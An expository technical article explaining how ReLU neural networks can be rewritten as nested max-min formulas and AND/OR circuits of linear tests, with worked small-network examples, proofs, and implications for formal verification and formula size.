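# ReLU networks as logical circuits and min-max formulas: what the equivalence offers verification

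## What does it mean to verify a ReLU network, and what is an activation state?

Verifying a neural network means proving that it behaves acceptably on every input in some set. The set is usually infinite, for example all slightly brighter or darker versions of one photograph, so testing samples may find a failure but can't prove that there are none. Much of the theory concerns ReLU networks, which compute functions made of finitely many flat pieces. Linear algebra and logic can handle these pieces exactly.

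Any ReLU network can also be written exactly as nested maxima and minima of affine functions. Checking whether the output is non-negative then amounts to evaluating a circuit of AND and OR gates whose inputs are linear tests. *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits* (Snyder and Vishwanath, 2020) derives such circuits to interpret trained networks and explain why they generalise to new data. Whether the circuits also help prove properties of a network is a separate question that depends on a few definitions.

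### The network and its states

A ReLU network passes its input through a series of layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds them up and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. Functions of this kind (weighted sum plus constant) are affine. A hidden neuron, meaning any neuron before the output, then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output layer has no ReLU. With two hidden layers and a single output number, the network computes

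N(x) = A3 · ReLU(A2 · ReLU(A1 · x + b1) + b2) + b3

where the matrices A hold the weights, the vectors b hold the biases, and ReLU acts on each entry separately.

A hidden neuron is on at an input x if its pre-activation is positive, and off if it is zero or negative. The activation state of the network at x is the list of its hidden neurons' values, in a fixed order, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Many authors call this an "activation pattern"; "state" is Snyder and Vishwanath's word. All the inputs that share a state form an activation region.

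The network is affine on each region because fixing the state removes every choice that the ReLUs could make. A neuron that is on passes its pre-activation through unchanged, and a neuron that is off outputs 0. In matrix terms, the state supplies a diagonal matrix of 0s and 1s for each hidden layer, and the formula becomes

N(x) = A3 · D2 · (A2 · D1 · (A1 · x + b1) + b2) + b3

which contains only multiplication by constants and addition. The same substitution turns every pre-activation into an affine function of x. The region is therefore the solution set of one linear inequality per hidden neuron, "> 0" where the state has a 1 and "≤ 0" where it has a 0, and a set of that kind is always convex. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove this layer by layer. The first layer's pre-activations do not depend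 on the state at all, so the first group of inequalities picks out exactly the inputs that put the first layer in the prescribed state. On those inputs the second layer really does receive the affine functions that the formula assigns to it, and the argument repeats.

### The five-neuron network

A network with one input and five hidden neurons is small enough to work out by hand. Its first layer is

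- h0 = ReLU(x + 10)
- h1 = ReLU(5x + 2)
- h2 = ReLU(2 − 5x)

The two neurons of the second layer have the pre-activations

- g1 = −5 + h0 − h1
- g2 = 15 − h0 − h2

and the output is N(x) = −4 + ReLU(g1) + ReLU(g2).

At x = −2, the first-layer pre-activations are 8, −8 and 12, so h0 = 8, h1 = 0 and h2 = 12. Then g1 = 3 and g2 = −5, and the output is −4 + 3 + 0 = −1. The activation state, in the order h0, h1, h2, g1, g2, is 10110.

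If x varies while that state stays fixed, h1 remains zero, so g1 = −5 + (x + 10) = x + 5 and g2 = 15 − (x + 10) − (2 − 5x) = 4x + 3. The state requires g1 > 0 and g2 ≤ 0, which means −5 < x ≤ −0.75, and the three first-layer inequalities hold for all such x. On that interval, N(x) = −4 + (x + 5) = x + 1. The same calculation for the other states gives the full table.

| Inputs | State (h0 h1 h2 g1 g2) | N(x) | Sign of N |
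|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −10 | 00100 | −4 | negative |
| −10 < x ≤ −5 | 10100 | −4 | negative |
| −5 < x ≤ −0.75 | 10110 | x + 1 | changes at x = −1 |
| −0.75 < x ≤ −0.4 | 10111 | 5x + 4 | positive |
| −0.4 < x < 0.4 | 11111 | 2 | positive |
| 0.4 ≤ x < 0.75 | 11011 | 4 − 5x | positive |
| 0.75 ≤ x < 5 | 11001 | 1 − x | changes at x = 1 |
| x ≥ 5 | 11000 | −4 | negative |

The output is −4 on the far left, rises through zero at x = −1, levels off at a value of 2, and falls through zero at x = 1. So N(x) ≥ 0 exactly on the interval [−1, 1]. N changes sign only in the regions of the states 10110 and 11001.

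The three first-layer neurons switch once each, at x = −10, −0.4 and 0.4, and the second-layer neurons switch twice each. The pre-activation g1 rises as x + 5 until h1 switches on at −0.4, then falls as 3 − 4x. It therefore crosses zero at −5 and 0.75. Similarly, g2 crosses zero at −0.75 and 5. These seven switching points divide the line into eight intervals.

### Eight states out of thirty-two

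Five neurons allow 2⁵ = 32 lists of 0s and 1s. The eight in the table are the realised states, the ones that at least one input produces. Of the other 24, fifteen have h0 off and something other than 0100 in the remaining places. These are impossible because h0 is off only when x ≤ −10, which forces h1, g1 and g2 off and h2 on. Four more have h0 on with h1 and h2 both off, which would require x ≤ −0.4 and x ≥ 0.4 at once. The second layer rules out the last five. For instance, 10101 would require x ≤ −5 for g1 to be off and x > −0.75 for g2 to be on.

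For a larger network nobody would do this by eye, but a computer can test any single list with a linear program. A linear program is the problem of finding the smallest or largest value of an affine function over all points that satisfy a given finite set of linear inequalities, and algorithms exist that solve it in polynomial time. To test a list, write down its inequalities, one per hidden neuron, and ask how large a gap above zero the "on" pre-activations can all have at once. If the best gap is positive, some input produces the list. (A list with no 1s needs only a check that its inequalities have a solution.)

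Trained networks tend to fall much further short of 2ⁿ than this toy example. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, trained small networks on images of handwritten digits and counted the activation regions that intersect a two-dimensional slice of the input space. The count started near half the square of the number of neurons and changed little during training. The slice misses some regions, so the count does not cover the whole input space.

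The number of activation states can depend on how they are defined. If a neuron with a pre-activation of zero counts as "off", every input has exactly one state, but some regions can have no volume. Stargalla and colleagues give a network with two inputs and six hidden neurons that has seven activation regions, only five of which are full-dimensional. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, keep only the states that occur on full-dimensional pieces. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, lets neighbouring regions share the points where a pre-activation is exactly zero. The five-neuron network has eight states under all these conventions, since no two of its neurons switch at the same input.

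A linear region is a connected piece of the input space on which the function has a single slope. Hanin and Rolnick warn that authors often conflate it with an activation region. The first two rows of the table are two activation regions but one linear region, because h0 switches at −10 without affecting the output.

### The verification question

A verification query consists of a network, a set X of allowed inputs and a requirement on the output. For a network with a single output the standard form is:

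**Is N(x) ≥ 0 for every x in X?**

An input in X with N(x) < 0 is a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to make the answer no. Answering yes requires proving that N(x) ≥ 0 for every x in X, or equivalently that the minimum of N over X is at least 0. For the five-neuron network, the answer is yes on X = [−0.5, 1] and no on X = [−0.5, 1.2], where N(1.2) = −0.2.

*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) treats this form as canonical, because any requirement built with AND and OR from linear inequalities on the outputs can be encoded as a few extra layers at the end of the network. A threshold is the simplest case. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes an aircraft collision-avoidance network that scores each possible manoeuvre. One requirement is that the score for doing nothing stays below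 1500 when the other aircraft is slow and more than 55,947 feet away. Setting N(x) = 1500 − score puts this requirement in the standard form, except when the score is exactly 1500.

Robustness, which Albarghouthi calls the most-studied property, takes one more step to express as the standard query. A classifier scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose it correctly labels an input as class t, and let X be the set of inputs close to that one, such as all images in which no pixel has changed by more than 0.1. For a rival class j, the margin is y_t(x) − y_j(x), the true class's score minus the rival's. If the margin is positive on all of X, j scores below t for every input in X. Because the margin is a difference of two outputs, the last affine layer can compute it directly. This gives a ReLU network with the same hidden neurons and one output, N(x) = y_t(x) − y_j(x),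 and robustness against j is the standard query for N.

With several rival classes, one can run a query for each or a single query on the smallest margin. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) does the latter for a three-class network by appending a layer that outputs min{y0 − y1, y0 − y2}. The result is still a ReLU network, since min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

Suppose the five-neuron network is such a margin. At the input 0.5, the classifier is robust to changes of up to 0.5 but not to changes of up to 0.6, because the rival class wins at 1.1. The two classes tie at x = 1. Many papers, including *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), require a strictly positive margin and would reject X = [0, 1] because of this tie. The condition N(x) ≥ 0 accepts X, and Snyder and Vishwanath likewise assign the label True whenever N(x) ≥ 0.

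### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, in addition, it settles every query given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound. Many practical verifiers compute a lower bound on N from a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that all the network's true behaviours satisfy. If the bound is at least 0, the property holds. If it is negative, the network may violate the property, or the bound may just be loose.

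The table suggests a complete method. Suppose linear inequalities define X, as they do for a box. For each of the 2ⁿ lists, a linear program minimises the corresponding affine function over the part of X that satisfies the list's inequalities. (The solver can replace ">" with "≥" because N is continuous, so neighbouring pieces agree where they meet.) The property holds if no minimum is negative. Otherwise, any input that gives a negative minimum is a counterexample. Five neurons require at most 32 small linear programs, but a hundred could require about 10³⁰. Cleverer methods avoid most of that work on many networks, but probably not on all. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) notes that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

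In practice, a verifier can run out of time, and a wrong answer is worse than no answer. The field's annual competition sets a separate timeout for each query. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and an incorrect result loses 150 points (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

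These definitions assume exact real numbers, but computers round. The five-neuron network on X = [−1, 1] has a minimum of exactly 0, and in a network with less simple weights, a rounding error could move such a minimum above or below 0. The competition's organisers now require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output satisfies it only to within 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise and concede that cases very close to the boundary can still depend on numerical details.

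### Atoms, AND and OR

Square brackets around a condition stand for its truth value, so [N(x) ≥ 0] is either true or false at each input. An atom is a single linear test, [a·x + b ≥ 0], which is true on one side of a flat boundary and false on the other. AND combines tests into one that is true when all of them are true; OR gives one that is true when at least one is. For the five-neuron network, the table gives

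[N(x) ≥ 0] = [x + 1 ≥ 0] AND [1 − x ≥ 0]

and N(x) = −4 exactly when [−x − 5 ≥ 0] OR [x − 5 ≥ 0].

Two numbers are both non-negative exactly when their minimum is, so AND corresponds to the minimum. At least one of them is non-negative exactly when their maximum is, so OR corresponds to the maximum. A formula for N made of maxima and minima of affine functions therefore converts directly into a circuit of ORs and ANDs over atoms. In this example, two atoms replaced five neurons, but finding them required the whole table of states. Constructing the max-min formula starts from the weights instead.

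## How does a ReLU network become a max-min formula and then a circuit?

Snyder and Vishwanath start from a small identity. The two arguments of max(0, z) are the values of μz when μ is 0 or 1:

max(0, z) = max over μ in {0, 1} of μz

The maximum is at μ = 1 when z is positive and at μ = 0 when z is negative. When z = 0, both choices give 0. So the neuron's actual on/off value always attains the maximum.

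If the next layer multiplies the ReLU by a negative weight, the maximum turns into a minimum:

−max(0, z) = min over τ in {0, 1} of −τz

The actual on/off value also attains this minimum. Below, maxima range over on/off values μ, and minima range over on/off values τ.

### One hidden layer

Take the network N(x) = 1 + 2ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(x), which has two hidden neurons. The first has a positive output weight, so it gets a μ. The second has a negative one, so it gets a τ:

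N(x) = 1 + (max over μ of 2μ(x − 2)) + (min over τ of −τx)

Since μ and τ occur in separate terms, the best value of one does not depend on the other, and both operations can move to the front:

N(x) = max over μ of min over τ of [1 + 2μ(x − 2) − τx]

Once μ and τ have values, the bracket is an affine function of x. There are four of them:

| | τ = 0 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 0 | 1 | 1 − x |
| μ = 1 | 2x − 3 | x − 3 |

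Taking the minimum along each row and then the maximum of the two results gives

N(x) = max( min(1, 1 − x), min(2x − 3, x − 3) )

At x = 5, for instance, the network computes 1 + 6 − 5 = 2, and the formula gives max(min(1, −4), min(7, 2)) = 2.

Three of the four functions are pieces of N, which equals 1 up to x = 0, then 1 − x up to x = 2, then x − 3. The fourth, 2x − 3, comes from μ = 1 and τ = 0, which would require x to be both above 2 and at most 0. No input satisfies both conditions, and N does not equal 2x − 3 on any interval. The formula still includes this function because μ and τ vary independently.

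### Deeper networks and the net operand

With more hidden layers, the sign of a single weight no longer determines whether a neuron needs a maximum or a minimum. A neuron's negative weight into the next layer may be followed by a second negative weight on the path to the output, which makes the neuron's overall effect positive.

To keep track of this, we split each weight matrix A into A⁺ − A⁻, where A⁺ keeps the positive entries, A⁻ holds the absolute values of the negative entries, and both are zero elsewhere. Neither matrix has a negative entry. For a network with two hidden layers, μ and τ are each a full list of on/off values, with parts μ1 and τ1 for the first hidden layer and μ2 and τ2 for the second. Like the earlier activation states, each part acts as a diagonal matrix of 0s and 1s.

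The first-layer pre-activations are A1 · x + b1, with no choices involved. The second-layer pre-activations become

Q(μ1, τ1, x) = b2 + A2⁺ · μ1 · (A1 · x + b1) − A2⁻ · τ1 · (A1 · x + b1)

and the output becomes

P(μ, τ, x) = b3 + A3⁺ · μ2 · Q(μ1, τ1, x) − A3⁻ · τ2 · Q(τ1, μ1, x)

In the last term, τ1 and μ1 have changed places inside Q because, as with a single ReLU, a minus sign turns a maximum into a minimum and vice versa. Exchanging the two lists keeps every μ under a maximum and every τ under a minimum.

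Snyder and Vishwanath call P the net operand. For a deeper network the same rule repeats, with one exchange at each negative weight. The letter a neuron gets depends on the product of the weights along a path from the neuron to the output. If the product is positive, increasing the neuron's value increases the output along that path, and the neuron's on/off value there comes from μ. If the product is negative, the on/off value comes from τ.

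In the five-neuron network, g1 = −5 + h0 − h1, g2 = 15 − h0 − h2, and both have output weight 1. The neuron h0 raises the output through g1 and lowers it through g2, so it needs a μ on one path and a τ on the other. Writing each entry with the name of its neuron, the net operand is

P(μ, τ, x) = −4 + μ_g1 · (−5 + μ_h0 · (x + 10) − τ_h1 · (5x + 2)) + μ_g2 · (15 − τ_h0 · (x + 10) − τ_h2 · (2 − 5x))

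If the output weight of g1 were −1 instead, the exchange would apply, and the term would be −τ_g1 · (−5 + τ_h0 · (x + 10) − μ_h1 · (5x + 2)). The variable for h1 would now be a μ because two negative weights lie between h1 and the output.

Letting μ and τ each run over the eight realised states gives 64 pairs, but many pairs produce the same function. Only the second-layer part of μ makes a difference here, because h0 is on in every realised state in which g1 is on. τ contributes only its first-layer part. This leaves a table of sixteen cells, whose columns give τ's values for h0, h1 and h2.

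| On in μ | τ = 001 | τ = 101 | τ = 111 | τ = 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither g1 nor g2 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| g1 only | x + 1 | x + 1 | −4x − 1 | −4x − 1 |
| g1 and g2 | 6x + 14 | 5x + 4 | 2 | 4 − 5x |
| g2 only | 5x + 9 | 4x − 1 | 4x − 1 | 1 − x |

Snyder and Vishwanath's program merges duplicates in a similar way. At each layer, it treats two states as one if they differ only at neurons whose weights are zero in the relevant matrix.

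### The saddle inequality

The table holds ten different functions, and N has only six different pieces. It is not obvious that maxima and minima over such a mixture should give back N exactly. The reason is an inequality that holds at each input separately. Write σ(x) for the true activation state at x. Then, for all lists μ and τ,

**P(μ, σ(x), x) ≤ N(x) ≤ P(σ(x), τ, x)**

A wrong μ can only make the result too small if the true state is in τ's place, and a wrong τ can only make it too large if the true state is in μ's place. With the true state in both places, P is the network's calculation, so P(σ(x), σ(x), x) = N(x).

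In the five-neuron network at x = −2, the true state is 10110 and N(−2) = −1. The matching cell is in the row "g1 only" and the column 101. At x = −2, its value of −1 is the largest in its column (−4, −1, −6, −9) and the smallest in its row (−1, −1, 7, 7), which makes the cell a saddle point.

The proof works through the layers from the input to the output. Fix x and write σ for σ(x). The first-layer pre-activations don't depend on μ or τ, so they equal their true values. Now take any hidden neuron. Let z be its true pre-activation and let p(μ, τ) be the function that the recursion assigns to it. Suppose the inequality already holds for this neuron, meaning that p(μ, σ) ≤ z ≤ p(σ, τ) for all μ and τ. The neuron feeds into the next layer with some weight w, and its true contribution there is w · max(0, z). The contribution that the recursion computes for the pair (μ, σ) is never larger than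 the true one:

- If w is positive, the computed contribution is w · m · p(μ, σ), where m is the neuron's entry in μ. For m = 0 this is 0, and the true contribution is at least 0. For m = 1 it is w · p(μ, σ), which is at most wz and so at most w · max(0, z).
- If w is negative, the two lists change places, and the computed contribution is w · s · p(σ, μ), where s is the neuron's entry in σ. For s = 0 the neuron really is off, and both contributions are 0. For s = 1 it is on. Then p(σ, μ) is at least z, and multiplying by the negative w reverses this, so the computed contribution is at most wz.

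Adding the bias and all the contributions shows that the left half of the inequality holds in the next layer. The same argument with every inequality reversed proves the right half. Repeating this up to the output proves the result for N.

The lists must be exchanged when a weight is negative. Otherwise, the recursion would use p(μ, σ), which is at most z, and multiplying by the negative weight would give a bound in the wrong direction.

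### The order of maxima and minima

Theorem 1 in Snyder and Vishwanath's paper states the exact formula with the layers nested, starting from the last hidden layer. For two hidden layers it is

N(x) = max over μ2 of min over τ2 of max over μ1 of min over τ1 of P(μ, τ, x)

where each list runs over all combinations of 0s and 1s. Their Theorem 5 gives a simpler version. If μ and τ run over the realised states only, all the maxima can go in front of all the minima, or the other way round:

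N(x) = max over μ of min over τ of P(μ, τ, x) = min over τ of max over μ of P(μ, τ, x)

For most functions of two variables the two orders give different numbers. One relation always holds, though. In any table of numbers, the largest row minimum is at most the smallest column maximum, because the cell where that row and that column meet lies between the two. The saddle inequality then closes the gap in four steps:

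1. N(x) is the minimum over τ of P(σ(x), τ, x), since no τ goes below N(x) and τ = σ(x) reaches it.
2. The largest row minimum is therefore at least N(x), because σ(x) is one of the rows.
3. The smallest column maximum is at least the largest row minimum.
4. The smallest column maximum is also at most N(x), because σ(x) is one of the columns, and no μ in that column goes above N(x).

Both orders equal N(x), since N(x) bounds them from below and above. Changing a "max of min" into a "min of max" can raise a value but never lower it, and a series of such changes leads from the row-first order through the nested formula to the column-first order. The nested formula therefore lies between the two and also equals N(x). Snyder and Vishwanath prove Theorem 1 separately, by induction on the number of layers. One step exchanges maxima with minima without comment. For arbitrary functions such an exchange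 could change the value, so the step relies on the saddle inequality.

For the five-neuron network, the row-first order gives

N(x) = max( −4, min(x + 1, −4x − 1), min(6x + 14, 5x + 4, 2, 4 − 5x), min(5x + 9, 4x − 1, 1 − x) )

At x = 0 the four entries are −4, −1, 2 and −1, so N(0) = 2, as the network itself computes.

The four steps assume only that the list of states contains σ(x). Adding states that no input produces therefore doesn't change the formula's value, so someone who doesn't know the realised states can use all 2ⁿ combinations and still get N. If a verification query concerns only the inputs in a set X, the states that occur within X are enough. But if a state is missing, the formula can be wrong at the inputs that have that state. Suppose someone samples the network N(x) = 1 + 2ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(x) only at negative inputs. Both neurons are off there, so the list contains a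 single state, and the formula reduces to the constant 1. At x = 2 it still gives 1, while N(2) = −1, so a verifier using this formula would wrongly certify that N(2) is positive.

Snyder and Vishwanath collected the realised states by evaluating each network on a grid of inputs. For a network with two inputs, the formula over all the realised states they found matched the network's output to within rounding error. However, a grid can miss a small region, and it is impractical when there are many inputs. They describe how to compute the realised states efficiently from the weights as an open question.

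### From maxima and minima to OR and AND

The match between maximum and OR, and between minimum and AND, also holds when the operations are nested, as Snyder and Vishwanath note in Proposition 1. Let f(α, β) be any function of two choices, each from a finite set. The statement

[max over α of min over β of f(α, β) ≥ 0]

says that there is an α such that f(α, β) ≥ 0 for all β. An OR over α of ANDs over β of the tests [f(α, β) ≥ 0] says exactly the same. For a formula with more layers, one applies the proposition repeatedly from the outside in.

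Since each P(μ, τ, x) is affine in x, each test [P(μ, τ, x) ≥ 0] is an atom. The nested formula for a network with d hidden layers gives 2d alternating levels of gates. By Theorem 5, two levels are enough, however deep the network is. They form an OR-of-ANDs circuit if the maximum is outermost and an AND-of-ORs circuit if the minimum is outermost.

For the network with one hidden layer, the OR-of-ANDs circuit is

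([1 ≥ 0] AND [1 − x ≥ 0]) OR ([2x − 3 ≥ 0] AND [x − 3 ≥ 0])

The atom [1 ≥ 0] is always true, so the first bracket means x ≤ 1. The second requires x ≥ 1.5 and x ≥ 3, which just means x ≥ 3. So N(x) ≥ 0 exactly when x ≤ 1 or x ≥ 3. The other order gives

([1 ≥ 0] OR [2x − 3 ≥ 0]) AND ([1 − x ≥ 0] OR [x − 3 ≥ 0])

Here the first bracket is always true and the second again means x ≤ 1 or x ≥ 3.

The five-neuron network shows how different the two circuits can look. Reading its table by rows, the row of −4s is never true, and the other three rows hold on [−1, −0.25], [−0.8, 0.8] and [0.25, 1]. These intervals overlap, and the OR of the three is [−1, 1]. Reading by columns, the four ORs simplify to x ≥ −7/3, x ≥ −1, "always true" and x ≤ 1. The AND of these is

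[x + 1 ≥ 0] AND [1 − x ≥ 0]

which is the two-atom circuit found earlier from the full list of the network's pieces. This time it came from the weights and the realised states.

The circuit preserves the sign of N but not its value. Dropping redundant atoms from the one-hidden-layer circuit leaves [1 − x ≥ 0] OR [x − 3 ≥ 0], which is still correct for every x. The corresponding formula, max(1 − x, x − 3), does not equal N. At x = −5 it gives 6, while N(−5) = 1. Removing the atom [1 ≥ 0] doesn't change the circuit's output because the atom is always true, but removing the corresponding constant 1 from the formula lets its value grow as x decreases.

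So a circuit built for the threshold 0 can't tell a margin of 0.001 from a margin of 100. To test another threshold c, one has to go back to the max-min formula and use the atoms [P(μ, τ, x) ≥ c], with the gates unchanged. For c = 1, the one-hidden-layer example becomes

([1 ≥ 1] AND [1 − x ≥ 1]) OR ([2x − 3 ≥ 1] AND [x − 3 ≥ 1])

which is true when x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 4. The value N(x) is the largest c for which the circuit is true at x, so the whole family of circuits contains everything that the formula does. Replacing ≥ with > throughout gives the strict version that some definitions of robustness require.

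Other exact forms of the same functions don't turn into circuits so easily. In *Representing Piecewise Linear Functions by Functions with Small Arity*, Koutschan, Moser and colleagues (2023) mention two besides nested maxima and minima, namely a difference of two convex functions and a sum of maxima with positive or negative coefficients. They prove that, for n inputs, the maxima in the sum need at most n + 1 affine functions each. The network 1 + 2ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(x) already has both forms. But the signs of two numbers don't determine the sign of their sum or difference, so no gate can replace the plus or minus.

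### The older theorem for piecewise affine functions

Max-min forms were known to exist before anyone derived one from a network's weights. In *Max-Min Representation of Piecewise Linear Functions* (2002), Ovchinnikov proved that every continuous function made of finitely many affine pieces on a closed convex domain is a maximum of minima of those pieces. The result is also associated with Tarela and Martínez, and some authors call it the lattice representation theorem. It applies to ReLU networks because they compute functions of this kind.

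His construction starts from the pieces. For the one-hidden-layer network they are 1, 1 − x and x − 3. Mark every point where two pieces are equal, here x = 0, 2 and 4. Between these points the order of the pieces never changes. In each of the resulting regions, take the minimum of all the pieces that are at least as large as N there:

| Region | Pieces at or above N | Their minimum |
|---|---|---|
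| x < 0 | 1, 1 − x | min(1, 1 − x) |
| 0 < x < 2 | 1, 1 − x | min(1, 1 − x) |
| 2 < x < 4 | 1, x − 3 | min(1, x − 3) |
| x > 4 | x − 3 | x − 3 |

The maximum of the last column is N, and it simplifies to max(min(1, 1 − x), x − 3).

Each of these minima equals N on its own region, so their maximum is at least N everywhere. The maximum would exceed N only if a minimum from one region rose above N in another. Ovchinnikov rules this out with a lemma. For any two regions R and S, some piece is at or below N on R and at or above N on S. That piece is among those in the minimum for S, so that minimum can't exceed N on R. The lemma is easy to check when R and S are neighbours. The pieces that N follows on the two sides are equal along the border and, if they differ, their order reverses across it, so one of the two always qualifies. For regions further apart, Ovchinnikov uses induction on the number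 of borders between them.

The regions have to be fine enough for this. Ovchinnikov cuts at x = 4, where N doesn't bend, because two of N's pieces cross there. This cut is unnecessary in one dimension, but with two inputs, leaving out such cuts can make the formula wrong. Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, describe a function with five regions, each with its own piece. The pieces of regions 3 and 5 cross inside both regions, and no piece satisfies the lemma's condition for that pair, so the formula gives too large a value at some inputs in region 3. Cutting region 5 along the crossing line corrects the formula, and enough cuts of this kind always work.

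Failures like this seem to be rare. In *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks*, Preto and Finger (2026) report that only one of 1,100 randomly generated networks produced regions that failed the condition. Constructing the formula is the larger problem. To find the regions, their method lists the neurons' on/off combinations, whose number grows exponentially. It then solves a linear program for each pair of pieces to decide whether one lies above the other throughout a region, which requires m² linear programs for m pieces.

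Knowing the pieces without their regions would not help much, because many max-min formulas can be built from the same pieces. Each minimum is taken over a subset of the pieces, and a formula is a set of such subsets. M pieces have 2^M subsets, so there are 2^(2^M) candidate formulas (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2020, *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable*), or 256 for the three pieces above.

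*Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2023) proves in a few lines that every ReLU network has a min-max form, by observing that the network is piecewise affine and applying Ovchinnikov's theorem. This is enough when only existence matters, but the proof doesn't provide a way to compute the coefficients from a trained network. Chen and colleagues needed a more detailed result to design an algorithm that learns an unknown network from examples, so they derived a max-min form specifically for ReLU networks. They stress that the general theorem was not enough for their main result.

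Snyder and Vishwanath's construction supplies those details. Every coefficient in P(μ, τ, x) is a sum of products of the network's weights and biases, so anyone with the weights and a list of states can write the formula. The saddle inequality guarantees the result at each input whose state is on the list, so there is no need to compare pieces or cut regions. The set of inputs doesn't have to be convex either, whereas Ovchinnikov notes that his theorem fails on some non-convex domains.

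The drawback of the network-based formula is that it contains more than the function requires. Ovchinnikov's version uses only pieces of N, while the network-based version also contains functions such as 2x − 3, which come from pairing two different states. The number of pairs is the square of the number of states.

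## How large does the exact formula get?

The length of the formula depends on how many states μ and τ run over. With R states on the list, the formula has R rows of R affine functions each, so the circuit has R² atoms before any merging of duplicates. For the five-neuron network, three lists come to mind:

| States on the list | Number | Pairs (μ, τ) | Formula is exact on |
|---|---|---|---|
| all lists of 0s and 1s | 32 | 1,024 | every input |
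| realised states | 8 | 64 | every input |
| states realised in X = [−0.9, 0.9] | 5 | 25 | X |

For S hidden neurons, the first row becomes 2^S states and 4^S pairs. A hundred neurons give about 10⁶⁰ pairs.

The shortest list is enough for a query on X because, by the saddle inequality, the formula is exact at every input whose state is on the list. On [−0.9, 0.9] the five states are 10110, 10111, 11111, 11011 and 11001. After merging duplicates, they leave three rows of the earlier table:

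N(x) = max( min(x + 1, −4x − 1), min(5x + 4, 2, 4 − 5x), min(4x − 1, 1 − x) )

At x = −6, outside X, this formula gives −5 instead of −4, but a query on X never asks about that input.

The formula stays correct if we include extra states, so we don't need to know the five states exactly. A quick way to get a slightly longer list is to look for neurons that can't switch within X. For x between −0.9 and 0.9, the pre-activation of h0 lies between 9.1 and 10.9, so h0 is always on. The other four neurons are unstable, meaning each is on for some inputs in X and off for others. This leaves 2⁴ = 16 candidate states. On the smaller set [−0.3, 0.3], all five neurons stay on, and the formula reduces to the constant 2. The size therefore depends heavily on the query, and a robustness question about tiny changes to one input may need only a short formula even if the network is large.

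### A formula with 2^S affine functions

Chen and colleagues state a bound of 2^S on the number of different affine functions, whereas the pairs (μ, τ) could give up to 4^S. In their Theorem 4.15, each function comes from a single list of on/off values for the whole network. Their networks have no biases, but an extra input fixed at 1 can replace them if every layer passes it on. The formula is a maximum of minima over subsets of these functions, which they call clauses.

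The proof builds the formula from the inputs upwards, with a rule for each operation in the network:

- Applying a ReLU adds one clause, which contains only the zero function.
- Multiplying by a negative number turns a maximum of minima into a minimum of maxima. Getting back to a maximum of minima requires distributing one operation over the other, much like multiplying out brackets.
- Adding several formulas requires one new clause for every way of picking a clause from each. Formulas with m1, m2 and m3 clauses produce m1 · m2 · m3 clauses.

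A sum of 30 ReLUs, each with two clauses, has 2³⁰ clauses, about a billion. The theorem limits the number of different functions but not the number of clauses. The formula over realised states limits both because it has one clause per state.

The bound of 2^S also seems to need a correction. When two neurons share an earlier neuron, the rule for sums lets them use different on/off values for it. In the five-neuron network, this produces the function 6x + 14, with h0 on for g1 and off for g2, which no single state of the network gives. The bound still holds for any one network, because each piece of N comes from a single state and Ovchinnikov's theorem needs only those pieces. But Chen and colleagues also want two networks whose weights have matching signs to have the same clauses, and that may take a longer list of functions.

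### Pieces, regions and their number

An exact formula must contain at least as many affine functions as N has different pieces. At each input, a min-max formula takes the value of one of its affine functions. Suppose N follows some piece on a region with positive volume, and the formula doesn't contain that piece. Each function in the formula can agree with the piece only on a flat set with no volume, and finitely many such sets can't fill the region. So the formula must contain the piece. The size therefore lies between the number of pieces and the square of the number of realised states.

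For one hidden layer, there is a simple upper limit on the number of states. With two inputs, each neuron switches along a straight line. The kth line crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines, which cut it into at most k parts, and each part splits one region in two. S lines therefore give at most 1 + S + S(S − 1)/2 regions. With n inputs the limit is

C(S, 0) + C(S, 1) + … + C(S, n)

where C(S, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of S. If S is much larger than n, this grows like Sⁿ/n!. If S is at most n, it equals 2^S, and some networks reach it. The function ReLU(x1) + … + ReLU(xS) has a different piece for each set of positive inputs, so its formula needs all 2^S of them.

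Depth can have the same effect with a single input. The function t(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the output into each additional copy of t doubles the number of pieces. Ten copies in a row use 20 neurons and produce 1,024 pieces on [0, 1], whereas 20 neurons in one hidden layer could produce at most 21.

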